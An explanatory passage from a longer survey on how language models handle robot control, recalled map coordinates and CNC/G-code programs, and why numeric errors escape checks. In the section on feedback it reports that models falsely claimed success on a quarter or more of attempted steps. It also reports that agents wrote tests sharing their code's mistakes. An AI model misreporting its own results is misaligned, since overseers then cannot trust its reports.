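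By 2026 researchers could let a model see the result of each movement before it chose the next. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in July, compared several ways of connecting models to robots. In one, the model sent low-level commands directly. In others it wrote a Python controller, trained a controller by trial and error, or gave instructions to a controller that someone else had already trained.

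Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Outside the simulator, the models would also have been too slow. A legged robot needs a command about every 12 milliseconds, and the models took between 2.5 and 5 seconds to produce each one. The researchers paused the simulation during every call so that they could test more than the models' speed.

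A Python controller avoids the delay because the model writes the error-correction rule once, and the computer then applies it without calling the model again. Controllers written this way by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required.

Speed matters less for robot arms because they don't fall over. In these tests, models moved a gripper step by step through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement they received new pictures and force readings, feedback that the open-loop GPT-4 had lacked. Even so, the best model, Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of the tasks, and some models completed none. One reason is that the models couldn't read distances well enough from the pictures. Mythos Preview's success rate on a ten-task subset rose from 6% to 32% when it could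 place a cursor on the image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. Depth maps, which show distances across the whole picture as shading, made little difference.

Every language model completed far more tasks when it supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. None did as well as MolmoAct alone, because they overrode good movements. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often and scored below the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share.

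Berman and colleagues included one purely open-loop test, in which the model received an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every movement command for the four-legged robot before it set off, with no camera. Models generally struggled at first, but all improved after practice runs on the same hallway, and Mythos Preview needed only one example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even after 20 practice runs. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands and could not yet plan routes in general.

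A model with a camera can still misread the picture. In a trial with a real four-legged robot, the researchers drew crosshairs on the image to help Opus 4.6 steer. The model saw a small bin to the left of the crosshairs and judged the way clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

### Practice and written notes

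Newer models can keep up a long series of corrections, but each one still takes time. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a 30-second run of a simulated humanoid required 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The simulation was paused during these calls, which took about two and three-quarter hours in total.

A model can save much of that time by turning what it has learned into a program. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), researchers had Astra press an elevator button with a small mobile robot, and it wrote a short visual-feedback program without being asked. In simulation, information about the robot's dimensions and camera cut the average completion time by 57.4% compared with a version that had only the control interface.

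*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test followed an October trial with physical robot arms. For each of ten tasks, the model first gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It can write memory files, notes, code and reusable skills, and only these files are kept. The model then faces ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, and starts each one afresh with a copy of its files.

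This prevents the models from memorising a sequence, which they did in the hallway. A note that the box is 80 cm to the left is useless in the next room, but code that locates the box and walks the robot up to it still works.

| Model | Full successes, of 100 | Score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor, and walking the robot to its goal. The other models also succeeded in every episode of the walking task. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks.

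The models did worst at household work. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The spacing of piano keys is fixed, but a shirt can change shape when the robot touches it, so a position that was right before may be wrong afterwards. That may explain part of the difference, though dishes are rigid and nearly every attempt to load them also failed.

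Artificial Analysis tested every model after practice, so the scores alone don't show how much the notes contributed. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra and simulated robot arms. On five tasks, Astra completed 53.5% of the steps unaided and 73.0% after reading through a recording of one successful attempt. It completed 72.0% with only a text file of instructions, which it had written from the recording and revised once after seeing its results. The researchers chose tasks that at least one attempt had already solved completely, so the gain may not carry over to laundry.

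### Precision

Inserting a plug requires more precision than playing a piano key, which allows an error of several millimetres. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index and looks at precision tasks separately. It found no measurable progress on them between August 2025 and August 2026. In the following three months, the leading system's odds rose 21-fold.

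These are the odds that one system outscores another on the same benchmark. If August's leader had an even chance against some rival, odds 21 times higher would mean that November's leader beats that rival about 95% of the time. The odds don't measure position error, and a system can beat every rival at a task and still fail it most of the time. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model completes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

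The sudden improvement probably has a specific cause beyond better coding. Coding ability predicts most language models' ratings in the index fairly well, but GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend. A 400-point gap corresponds to tenfold odds. Playground believes developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, which would fit the figures, but it concedes that public results can't confirm this.

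Sharma and colleagues tested models on 22 robot tasks, including setting up laboratory equipment and assembling parts. GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% of the steps and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 43.6%. The researchers separated attempts with a bad plan from those with a good plan but poor aim. In one task, the robot had to place a beam to within 0.6 mm sideways. An attempt that missed this tolerance but came within 25 mm and 6° of the target counted as poor aim.

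By this division, 20% of the steps Astra attempted failed because of errors in the plan and another 20% because of errors in aim. For each model, only 2–6% of attempts failed because of a misinterpretation of the scene. The models often estimated the size of their own misses. Fable reported that the gripper was 3–4 mm off centre, and Astra once estimated that a tool's tip was about 1.5 cm too high.

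So inaccurate positions cause roughly half of the failures, about the same share as in GPT-4's trials. But these tasks are much harder than GPT-4's, in which it could leave the banana 5 cm from the pear and still pass.

### How much feedback is worth

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, measured the value of feedback to GPT-6 Astra by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. They tested the model on RoboColiseum, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. They had built a harness that shows the model current pictures and the robot's measured position, executes the movement it chooses, and then reports how far the actual movement differed from the requested one. The harness also keeps a short history of what the model has already tried.

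The researchers removed one component at a time on a small set of tasks. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results with the number of tasks:

| Component removed | Tested on | Success | Effort, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of movement error | 10 tasks | 90% → 80% | 16.7 → 35.6 planning decisions |
| Depth measurements | 10 tasks | 90% → 80% | 118.8 → 158.2 movement steps |
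| History of earlier attempts | 4 block layouts | 4 → 2 layouts | 27.5 → 66.5 planning decisions |

A fall from 90% to 80% on ten tasks means one more failure if each task ran once, which could easily be chance. The doubling of planning decisions is stronger evidence, but it also comes from ten tasks. The total rose by about 190, and one or two runs that looped until the step limit could account for much of that.

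In the "no feedback" condition, Astra still saw a new picture and the robot's measured position after every movement. In the cube example, it would no longer be told that the gripper had stopped 4 mm short, but it could still see the gap. The figures therefore measure the benefit of stating the error explicitly. A trajectory written entirely in advance would presumably do much worse.

In the two layouts that Astra lost when its history was removed, it picked up the block but then repeatedly tried almost the same unsuccessful placement, because it had no record of its earlier attempts. Current pictures show where the block is, but the model also needs to know what it did before to avoid repeating a wrong correction.

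Feedback doesn't make up for a missing skill either. All four models that Huang, Wang and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored zero at stacking bowls. GPT-4 had reached for the centre of the bowl. The 2026 models reached for the rim, but repeatedly failed to grip it and ran out of steps. On general manipulation they scored between 39% and 47%, compared with 63–66% for specialised robot models, but they were better at following instructions. In a separate trial, Astra picked up a charging plug but never lined it up with the phone.

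The harness rejects movements that the arm can't make and returns the reason to the model. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a different benchmark with a nearly identical name, also checks each trajectory for real robots against joint limits before running it. These checks, like a milling machine's travel limits, would pass the gripper position of 52 cm because the arm can reach it.

Models do better when they can try again. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Astra's success rate on a step rose from 34% with one try to 50% with five or more. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) likewise found that the usual limits on the number of steps can make the model look much less capable than it is. But a model tries again only if it detects that it has failed. Astra wrongly reported success on 24% of the steps it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 on 39%. Sharma and colleagues identified these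 errors by scoring each step from the simulator's record of every object's position, which the models couldn't access.

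## Latitudes and longitudes recalled from memory

Unlike a robot that can measure a cube's position with a camera, a model that has to put a monument on a map may have only the monument's name to work from. Unless it looks the place up, it has to recall the latitude and longitude from training. The code that uses these coordinates can't make them more accurate, but it can introduce errors by mixing up the axes or the units.

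### Three mistakes in one line

This line of Python puts St. Anne's Column, the Innsbruck monument from the first section, in the right place on a map. It uses GeoPandas, a popular mapping library:

```
column = gpd.GeoSeries([Point(11.394167, 47.265556)], crs="EPSG:4326")
```

`Point` takes the east–west coordinate first, so the longitude comes before the latitude. `EPSG:4326` is the standard code for latitude and longitude in degrees.

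One degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, so 0.01° is about 1.1 km and 0.001° is about 110 m. Degrees of longitude shrink towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. At Innsbruck's latitude the cosine is 0.679, so 0.01° of longitude is about 755 m.

| Mistake | What the code contains | Where the column ends up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong second decimal | 47.275556 | Farther north in Innsbruck | 1.1 km |
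| Axes swapped | `Point(47.265556, 11.394167)` | Gulf of Aden, off Somalia | 5,200 km |
| Wrong projection declared | `crs="EPSG:3857"` | Gulf of Guinea, on the equator | 5,400 km |

Latitude and longitude are easy to swap because both orders are common. In *Coordinates from Context*, Masis and O'Connor (2025) write single points with the latitude first and rectangular areas with the longitude first, in the same experiment. A range check catches a swap only if the longitude is beyond 90°, which no latitude can be. It would catch a swap for Tokyo, at about 139.7° E, but not for anywhere in Europe or Africa.

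*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a question in which the coordinates are swapped and a minus sign is missing. A friend's phone shows "86.91365, 40.43011", and the user asks which building she is in. The longitude comes first and lacks its minus sign, so even in the right order the coordinates are in western China. The question can be answered only because the user adds that she is in West Lafayette, Indiana.

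The third mistake is to declare a map projection that uses metres but leave the coordinates in degrees. A projection converts positions on the curved Earth to a flat grid, and most online maps use Web Mercator, or `EPSG:3857`. It measures in metres from the point where the equator meets the Greenwich meridian, which puts the column about 1,268,000 m east and 5,986,000 m north. If the code declares Web Mercator but gives the position in degrees, the software puts the column 11 m east and 47 m north of that point.

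Distances are also wrong when code treats coordinates in degrees as metres. No two places on Earth are then more than about 400 "metres" apart, so a search for pharmacies within 500 m of the column returns every pharmacy in the dataset. If the dataset covers only Innsbruck, the result may not look wrong.

Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *GeoContra*, call reading degrees as metres the most common numerical error in geographic information systems (GIS), the software for analysing map data. This error is easy to make in *GISAgentBench* (2026), a set of 349 tasks drawn from GIS practice, because its measurements are defined in local projections but several of its source datasets come in degrees.

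### How far off recalled coordinates are

In an early test, *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser, 2023) asked small open models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. With one wording of the prompt, the larger LLaMA model was off by an average of 386 km, but it gave coordinates for only 31% of the cities. When the prompt included three worked examples, it answered for 99% and the average error rose to 1,634 km. Bhandari and colleagues think the examples almost forced the models to give coordinates they hadn't learned. Without examples, a model might write only that Lobito is in Angola, which is correct and less harmful than an invented latitude.

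GPT-4 located settlements less accurately as their population fell. Roberts, Das and colleagues (2023), in *GPT4GEO*, asked it to locate 160 settlements, including the 30 most and the 30 least populated in their source. Its worst answer was 4,000 km off.

Two years later, Masis and O'Connor tested three open models on places from Wikipedia and gave the country along with each name. The average errors were 215 km for Llama 3.3 70B, 217 km for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and 326 km for Qwen2.5 72B. A few answers on the wrong continent can greatly raise an average, so the typical error may be much smaller. Medians would show the typical error, but these studies mostly report averages.

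For a single monument in a well-known city, the errors were much smaller. In the repeated test of St. Anne's Column in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, GPT-4o's answers were on average 214 m too far north and 39 m too far east, with a north–south scatter of 153 m. Gemini 2.0 Flash scattered by less than 20 m in either direction, but its answers centred on a point 316 m north of the column, so someone who asked it several times might have trusted the answers because they agreed. The researchers suspect that famous landmarks to the north, such as the Golden Roof, shifted the estimates towards them. Both models' errors fit that explanation, but the models may instead have imprecisely recalled a coordinate for the whole city, and a test of one monument can't distinguish the two explanations.

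LimoBench (Choudhary and colleagues, November 2026) has 70 questions about West Lafayette, ten for each of seven operations, such as finding a place's coordinates, measuring a route and listing the nearest supermarkets. A coordinate counts as correct if it is within 50 m of the true location. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest across the seven operations, at 12.0%. GPT-6 Sol scored 11.5% and the small GPT-6 Luna 3.1%. More reasoning took Luna more than four times as long and raised its score only to 4.3%, a small gain that one would expect if the model doesn't have the facts.

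In a smaller trial covering four cities, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were off by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. They generally did worse in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. These errors are smaller than the hundreds of kilometres in earlier studies, but the questions in this trial named the city. LimoBench's test area in West Lafayette is only 5.8 by 4.9 km, so an answer that is 2 km off identifies little more than the town. With ten questions per operation and city, the trial is too small for precise comparisons.

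Larger tests also find regional differences. *GPSBench* gave 14 models a coordinate and asked for the city. They were right 14.7% of the time in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. Models can recall only coordinates that people have written down, and some places' coordinates are written down far more often than others'. Masis and O'Connor cite a study of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used for training, that found geographic data in 19% of documents. Google Maps links, which often contain a place's name and coordinates, were a prominent source.

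### The map inside the model

Models do have a rough sense of where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for it in the internal activity of Llama 2, a family of open models. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through each model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of each name. They then fitted a probe, like those used on the small adding networks in the first section, but one that predicts a position instead of a digit:

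(latitude, longitude) = *aW*

Here *a* is the list of activations for one place, and *W* is a table of weights. The researchers chose *W* to make the squared errors small over the training places, with a penalty on large weights, and then tested the probe on other places.

For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world (an *R*² of 0.91). That is accurate enough to draw a recognisable world map, but not to find a street. The typical error is √(1 − *R*²), or 0.30, times the standard deviation of the coordinates. If the latitudes had a standard deviation of 20°, the typical error would be 6°, or more than 600 km. For places within New York City, *R*² was only 0.36, so the typical error was 80% of the error from always guessing the average position.

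Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted the probe with one country left out at a time. The probe then placed that country's locations in roughly the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but not at the right coordinates. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own internal coordinates and that the probe had memorised how to convert them to degrees. A model writing out a latitude has no probe, so it must do this conversion itself.

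The written form of the number makes this harder. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the tokens of a coordinate don't explicitly encode which places are close together. The latitudes 47.999 and 48.001 start with different numbers but are about 220 m apart, while 47.265 and 47.965 differ in one digit but are 78 km apart. An internal map accurate to a few kilometres could determine the first decimal and perhaps the second. A model prompted for six decimals still has to write digits for the rest.

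A probe can also find information that the model never uses, a limitation that Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. They also identified neurons that respond to location and altered some of them to test whether the model uses them. Models' answers also suggest that they use a rough map. The forum post *how does a blind model see the earth* describes asking models whether points on a worldwide grid are land or water. Their answers form an imperfect picture of the Earth.

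GPSBench shows that language models recall few coordinates precisely. The researchers gave each model a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude to within 0.1°, which is at most 11 km. On average the models got 8.3% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.4%. In one question, the city was San Diego at latitude 10.33384°, which rules out the one in California. A model that had memorised a geographic database could have answered these questions easily.

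### Mapping code with the coordinates supplied

Most benchmarks of mapping code supply the data and test what the program does with it, so they don't test recall of coordinates. *Can Large Language Models Generate Geospatial Code?* (2024) introduced an early one, GeoCode-Bench, with 8,000 short questions and 1,000 longer tasks such as writing and correcting code. Experts had to mark the code by hand.

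*AutoGEEval* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) automatically marks code that models write for Google Earth Engine, an online platform for analysing satellite images and other map data. In each of its 1,325 tests, the model reads a description of one function and writes code that calls it. The software then supplies the inputs, runs the code and compares the output with the expected answer. Of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3 did best, passing 71.6% of the tests on the first attempt. GPT-4o passed 59.0%, and the weakest model passed 31.4%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 76.9% when a test counted as passed if any of five attempts was right, but a user without the expected answer wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

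The software sorts failures into four types:

- syntax errors, such as a missing bracket
- parameter errors, where an input is missing or wrong, such as the name of a satellite image band
- invalid answers, where the code runs but returns the wrong result or the wrong type of data
- network errors, where Earth Engine's server keeps failing, usually because of faulty logic such as a bad loop

Code that swaps latitude and longitude would usually produce an invalid answer. In *GeoJSEval* (2025), a similar benchmark for JavaScript mapping code, invalid answers were the most common failure and made up over 50% of errors for more than half of the models. Few programs crashed while running.

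Xiao and colleagues found the same gap in newer models between how often programs run and how often they are correct. They tested DeepSeek-V4 on 7,079 tasks that used real map data from the Boston area, such as counting the bus stops near each school. Its programs ran 90.9% of the time, but only 47.6% both ran and passed every check for units, projections, methods and plausible output. The checks test for broken rules and don't compare results with known answers, so the share of correct programs could be higher or lower than 47.6%.

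### Looking the place up

A model doesn't have to remember a coordinate if it can look it up in a gazetteer, which is a list of place names with their positions, or through a geocoder, a service that searches such a list and often street addresses too. Choudhary and colleagues gave models 12 tools for finding places, measuring routes and searching areas in a copy of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 3.1% to 99.3%, while the average question took 0.2 seconds longer and cost 2.2 times as much, still a small fraction of a cent. Most other models scored above 92%, but the open GPT-OSS 120B reached 73.6%.

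The tools also return an identifier for each place, which the model passes to the next tool instead of retyping the latitude and longitude. If the model writes the coordinates into its own mapping code, it can still swap them or declare the wrong projection.

The 99.3% shows that Luna could use the map, but it doesn't measure the map's accuracy, because the researchers took the correct answers from the same copy of OpenStreetMap. A lookup also has to find the right entry. When the questions described places less directly, two of Luna's three errors came from choosing the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle. Towns that share a name cause the same problem. When Bhandari and colleagues had LLaMA complete sentences beginning "Albany is near", the places it named clustered around both Albany, New York, and Albany, California. Adding the state moved nearly all of them to New York. A geocoder needs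 the same detail, or it should return every match and let the user choose.

Geocoders have no entry for some places. *Studying Maps at Scale* (2025) ran hundreds of thousands of names from historical maps through two geocoders and estimated that they found 75.9% of the distinct names, with 95.7% of the matches correct. Out of every 100 names, about 73 were matched correctly, 3 were matched incorrectly and 24 were not found.

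When a place name is missing from gazetteers, specimen records can narrow down its position. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) compared several ways of doing this. A probabilistic model had the lowest median error, 1.43 km. GPT-5.1 had a higher median error but a lower average error, which means it made fewer extreme mistakes.

Geocoders make mistakes, which carry over to models that use their coordinates. Masis and O'Connor trained a small Llama model to locate places from descriptions such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". Its average error was 28 km when it received the correct coordinates of the places mentioned, and 152 km when it received coordinates from Google's geocoder. *Wrong yet Confident* (2026), a study of geocoding failures, describes a case in which Google's service matched an address to a real location in the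 wrong city. The service labelled the result ROOFTOP, its highest level of precision, but the point was 56 km from the delivery address.

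## Why a wrong coordinate is hard to notice

A latitude that puts a parcel 56 km from its address looks just like a correct one, and so does a hole position that is 10 mm out. An invented function stops a program as soon as it runs, but a wrong number usually doesn't. In Parametric CAD Bench v3, for example, 91% of the zero scores went to parts that the system had built and delivered. The argument that such mistakes call for an outside check has four steps:

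1. At most points in a program, the machine would accept many different numbers.
2. Often, nothing else in the program determines which of them is right.
3. Anyone checking the program therefore has to work out the geometry again, and a model checking its own work may repeat its mistake.
4. So finding the error takes information that is independent of the program and of whoever wrote it.

Steps 2 and 3 have important exceptions, and some of them make cheap checks possible.

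### A plate with four holes

A plate is 100 mm long and 60 mm wide, with a hole near each corner, 10 mm in from both edges. If zero is at the lower left corner, the holes belong at (10, 10), (90, 10), (90, 50) and (10, 50). A model writes this program, which drills the third hole at (90, 40):

```
G21 G90 G54
S1200 M3
G0 Z10
G98 G81 X10 Y10 Z-8 R2 F100
X90 Y10
X90 Y40
X10 Y50
G80 M5
M2
```

The parser reads the G-code first. For a straight move, LinuxCNC reports an error if a letter has no number after it, if the machine doesn't have the named axis, or if a cutting move has no feed rate. It doesn't check whether the position is correct, so it accepts Y40 even if the tool should go somewhere else.

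The next check is the machine's travel limits. On GRBL, a controller for small milling machines, a target beyond the machine's travel sets off a soft-limit alarm, according to Carbide 3D's *GRBL Alarm Codes*. The alarm would catch Y400 on a machine with 300 mm of travel, but not (90, 40), which is on the plate. With three decimals, there are 60,001 possible Y values from the plate's lower edge to its upper edge. The machine would accept any of them, but only 201 are within 0.1 mm of the correct 50.

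A person who reads the program without the drawing sees four pairs of round numbers, and Y40 looks as plausible as Y50. A careful reader may notice that the holes don't quite form a rectangle, but designers sometimes move one hole on purpose so that a part fits only one way round. With the drawing, the reader only has to compare eight numbers, but real programs are much longer. He, Nandi and Pai, in *Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing*, compare debugging 3D-printing files to debugging assembly language, because the files are long runs of constants that are hard to trace back to the original shape.

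The error in this plate is easiest to see in a picture. If the plate is 600 pixels wide on the screen, the third hole is 60 pixels too low, which most people would notice at once. A hole 0.3 mm out of place would still make the plate scrap at a tolerance of 0.1 mm, but it would be off by less than two pixels on the screen. The viewer also needs a reason to expect the holes to form a rectangle, either from the drawing or from experience with similar plates.

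Vision models are less reliable at this kind of comparison. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) showed six models an engineering drawing and a shaded picture and asked whether both showed the same part. They did in half the cases, and the models answered correctly in 52–67%. Adding dimensions to the drawings made a significant difference to only one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 4.5 points lower.

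These were mid-range models, and the drawing and the picture usually showed the part from different directions, which makes them harder to compare than two views of a plate from above. But the mismatched pictures showed different parts, and a picture of the right part with one hole moved would presumably be harder to reject.

A program can also match the drawing and still be wrong for how the machine is set up. Lee (2026) points out in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* that a toolpath with the right geometry can cause a collision if someone has changed the clamps or the size of the stock. If the operator has put a clamp over the top right corner, (90, 50) is dangerous, but a reader can't tell that from the program.

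### Code that can contradict itself

Step 2 is too strong for some code. A program may state the same fact in two ways, and a wrong number can then make the two statements disagree. The clearest case in G-code is an arc:

```
G1 X60 Y30
G3 X50 Y40 I-10 J0
```

The first line takes the cutter to (60, 30). In the second, I and J give the arc's centre relative to that point, which puts it at (50, 30), and the cutter moves anticlockwise to (50, 40). Both ends of an arc must be the same distance from its centre:

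√((60 − 50)² + (30 − 30)²) = √((50 − 50)² + (40 − 30)²) = 10

If the model writes Y41, the second distance is 11, and LinuxCNC stops with the message "Radius to end of arc differs from radius to start". For an arc of this size, LinuxCNC allows a difference of about 0.01 mm, which is a tighter tolerance than many drawings specify.

But the rule checks only that the end point is on the circle. The point (40, 30) is also 10 mm from the centre, so the controller would accept a half-circle in place of the quarter-circle. If the start and end points are both 10 mm too far to the right, the centre moves with them, and the arc has the right shape but is in the wrong place. The check does not apply if the program gives a radius (R10) instead of a centre, because the controller then calculates a centre that fits any end point up to 20 mm from the start.

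Controllers differ in how they use this redundancy, so the same faulty arc can stop one machine and run on another. Yaskawa's *G02 and G03 Circular Moves* describes an industrial controller that reports an error when the two distances differ by 0.002 mm. Marlin, which runs many 3D printers, doesn't check the end point and ends the arc at the angle of the destination, according to Rotrics' *[Marlin] G002-G003* (2020).

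3D-printing files have a similar rule for height. As He and colleagues explain, when a printer uses layers of equal thickness, each new height differs from the last by that thickness. With 0.2 mm layers, a file that goes from Z2.1 to Z2.3 and then to Z2.7 must contain a mistake. The rule doesn't help catch mistakes in the X and Y coordinates.

An outline has to end where it began, but whether checking this catches a wrong coordinate depends on the positioning mode. Incremental moves of X100, Y60, X-100 and Y-60 around the edge of the plate add up to zero. If the second move is mistakenly Y50, the path ends 10 mm below its starting point, and you can find the error by adding up the moves. With absolute coordinates, a wrong corner in the middle of the path distorts the outline but leaves it closed.

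The hole pattern can be checked too, because a rectangle's diagonals share a midpoint. The midpoint between the first and third holes is (50, 25), and the midpoint between the second and fourth is (50, 30), so the pattern isn't a rectangle. The check doesn't show which hole is wrong, since moving the fourth hole down to (10, 40) would also produce a rectangle. That could easily happen, because an omitted coordinate in G-code keeps its last value. If the model had shortened the line for the fourth hole to X10, the machine would have drilled it at (10, 40), and the program would have passed the check with two wrong holes.

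Named dimensions help in a different way, by leaving fewer numbers to check. In Python, the four positions could be:

```
length, width, edge = 100, 60, 10
holes = [(x, y) for x in (edge, length - edge)
                for y in (edge, width - edge)]
```

A reader now has three named numbers to compare with the drawing instead of eight. The code can't misplace the third hole alone, because a wrong `width` or `edge` would move at least two holes. But Willison warns that good variable names and convincing comments can give readers of generated code a false sense of security.

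### How well people check numbers

People are bad at checking numbers against a source. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) reports an experiment in which 195 students typed data from 30 sheets into a computer. Some typed everything once, some typed it once and then checked it by eye, and some typed it twice and resolved any differences (double entry). The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check.

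In a later experiment with 188 people, *Visual Checking* (Erosa, Anderson and colleagues, 2012) found that double entry corrected more errors than checking by eye or reading aloud, even after controlling for the extra time it takes. This is probably because a person seldom makes the same slip in the same place twice, so the second version is a fairly independent check on the first.

The advantage of double entry may be smaller in professional work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, which pools studies of medical data, reports errors in 0.29% of fields for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. That is only a twofold difference, but the figures come from different sets of studies, so the randomised experiments are better evidence about the methods.

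None of these people was reading G-code. The students had the correct numbers in front of them, whereas someone reading a toolpath often has to calculate what each number should be. But a machinist knows what parts usually look like and has more reason to care about the result.

### What a model misses in its own work

Models can find it harder to correct a mistake when it is their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models the same errors in two forms, once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own answer. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. If a model reaches the right answer with probability *a* when the error appears as its own, and *b* when it appears as the user's, its blind spot is

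1 − *a*/*b*

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 0.65. The average across the 14 models was 0.645.

Much of this gap seems to be habit, because adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank it by 89.3%. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained on many examples of self-correction, so the gap is probably much smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

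Tsui's results are more worrying for natural mistakes, which models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. In many of the other cases, the model may not have known the right answer, so it would make no difference who appeared to have made the mistake.

A fresh conversation doesn't solve the problem either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. The models couldn't have been knowingly defending their own work, so whatever made an answer seem right the first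 time probably did so again. A model that misreads a blurred 50 on a drawing as 40 may well make the same mistake when it checks.

Adding a second model as a reviewer helps somewhat, but many errors still go unnoticed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by another model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so the gain may come from having a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

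Agents can also run tests, but a test may contain the same mistake as the code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a way of calculating how structures deform under load. They studied 249 submissions that had failed the researchers' own tests. In 28.5% of these, the agent's tests shared an error with its code. In the plate example, such a test would expect the third hole at Y40.

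Weak tests were a more common problem. In 73.1% of the failed submissions the agent's tests covered too little, and in 70.3% the agent relied on generic checks that a wrong program can also pass. (A submission could have several faults.) For example, the faulty plate program would pass a generic check that the plate has four holes, all inside the edges. The percentages are approximate, because language models classified the failures and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases. Still, they suggest that step 3 puts too much weight on repeated mistakes, because more often the agents never tested the thing that was wrong.

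Writing good code and writing good tests are also partly separate skills. Without tools, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the tasks in 87.1% of attempts, the highest rate among 15 models. But only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Hamdi and colleagues then had one agent write the code and another write tests from the task description without seeing the code. The estimated chance of three successes in three attempts rose to 88.8%, from at most 78.8% for any single agent. The pair used Fable 5.1 and Astra, which the researchers hadn't tried as single agents, so stronger models may account for some of the gain.

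An independent source can be wrong too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, describes three models whose identical currency figures contradicted the reference answer. The reference used a scale factor that the specification had never defined, although the models might also have shared an error. If a program and a drawing disagree about the third hole, at least one of them is wrong, and someone has to check which.

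### From one coordinate to a thousand

Small error rates add up over a long program, as the first section showed for dropped carries. If errors are independent and one coordinate in 1,000 is wrong, a program with 1,000 coordinates has about a 37% chance of being entirely right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A 99% chance would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. People make far more errors than that when they type. At the pooled error rates for medical data, 1,000 numbers would all be right about 5% of the time with single entry and 25% with double entry.

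This calculation fails when errors have a common cause, such as a wrong coordinate frame, which makes every coordinate in a program wrong. If one program in 1,000 uses the wrong frame and the other 999 contain no mistakes, the average error rate per coordinate is still 0.001, but 99.9% of the programs are entirely right, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. A code-writing agent that calculates its coordinates with formulas tends to make errors of this kind, such as a wrong sign in a sideways setup. Its reliability therefore depends more on how many setups a part needs than on how many coordinates the program contains.

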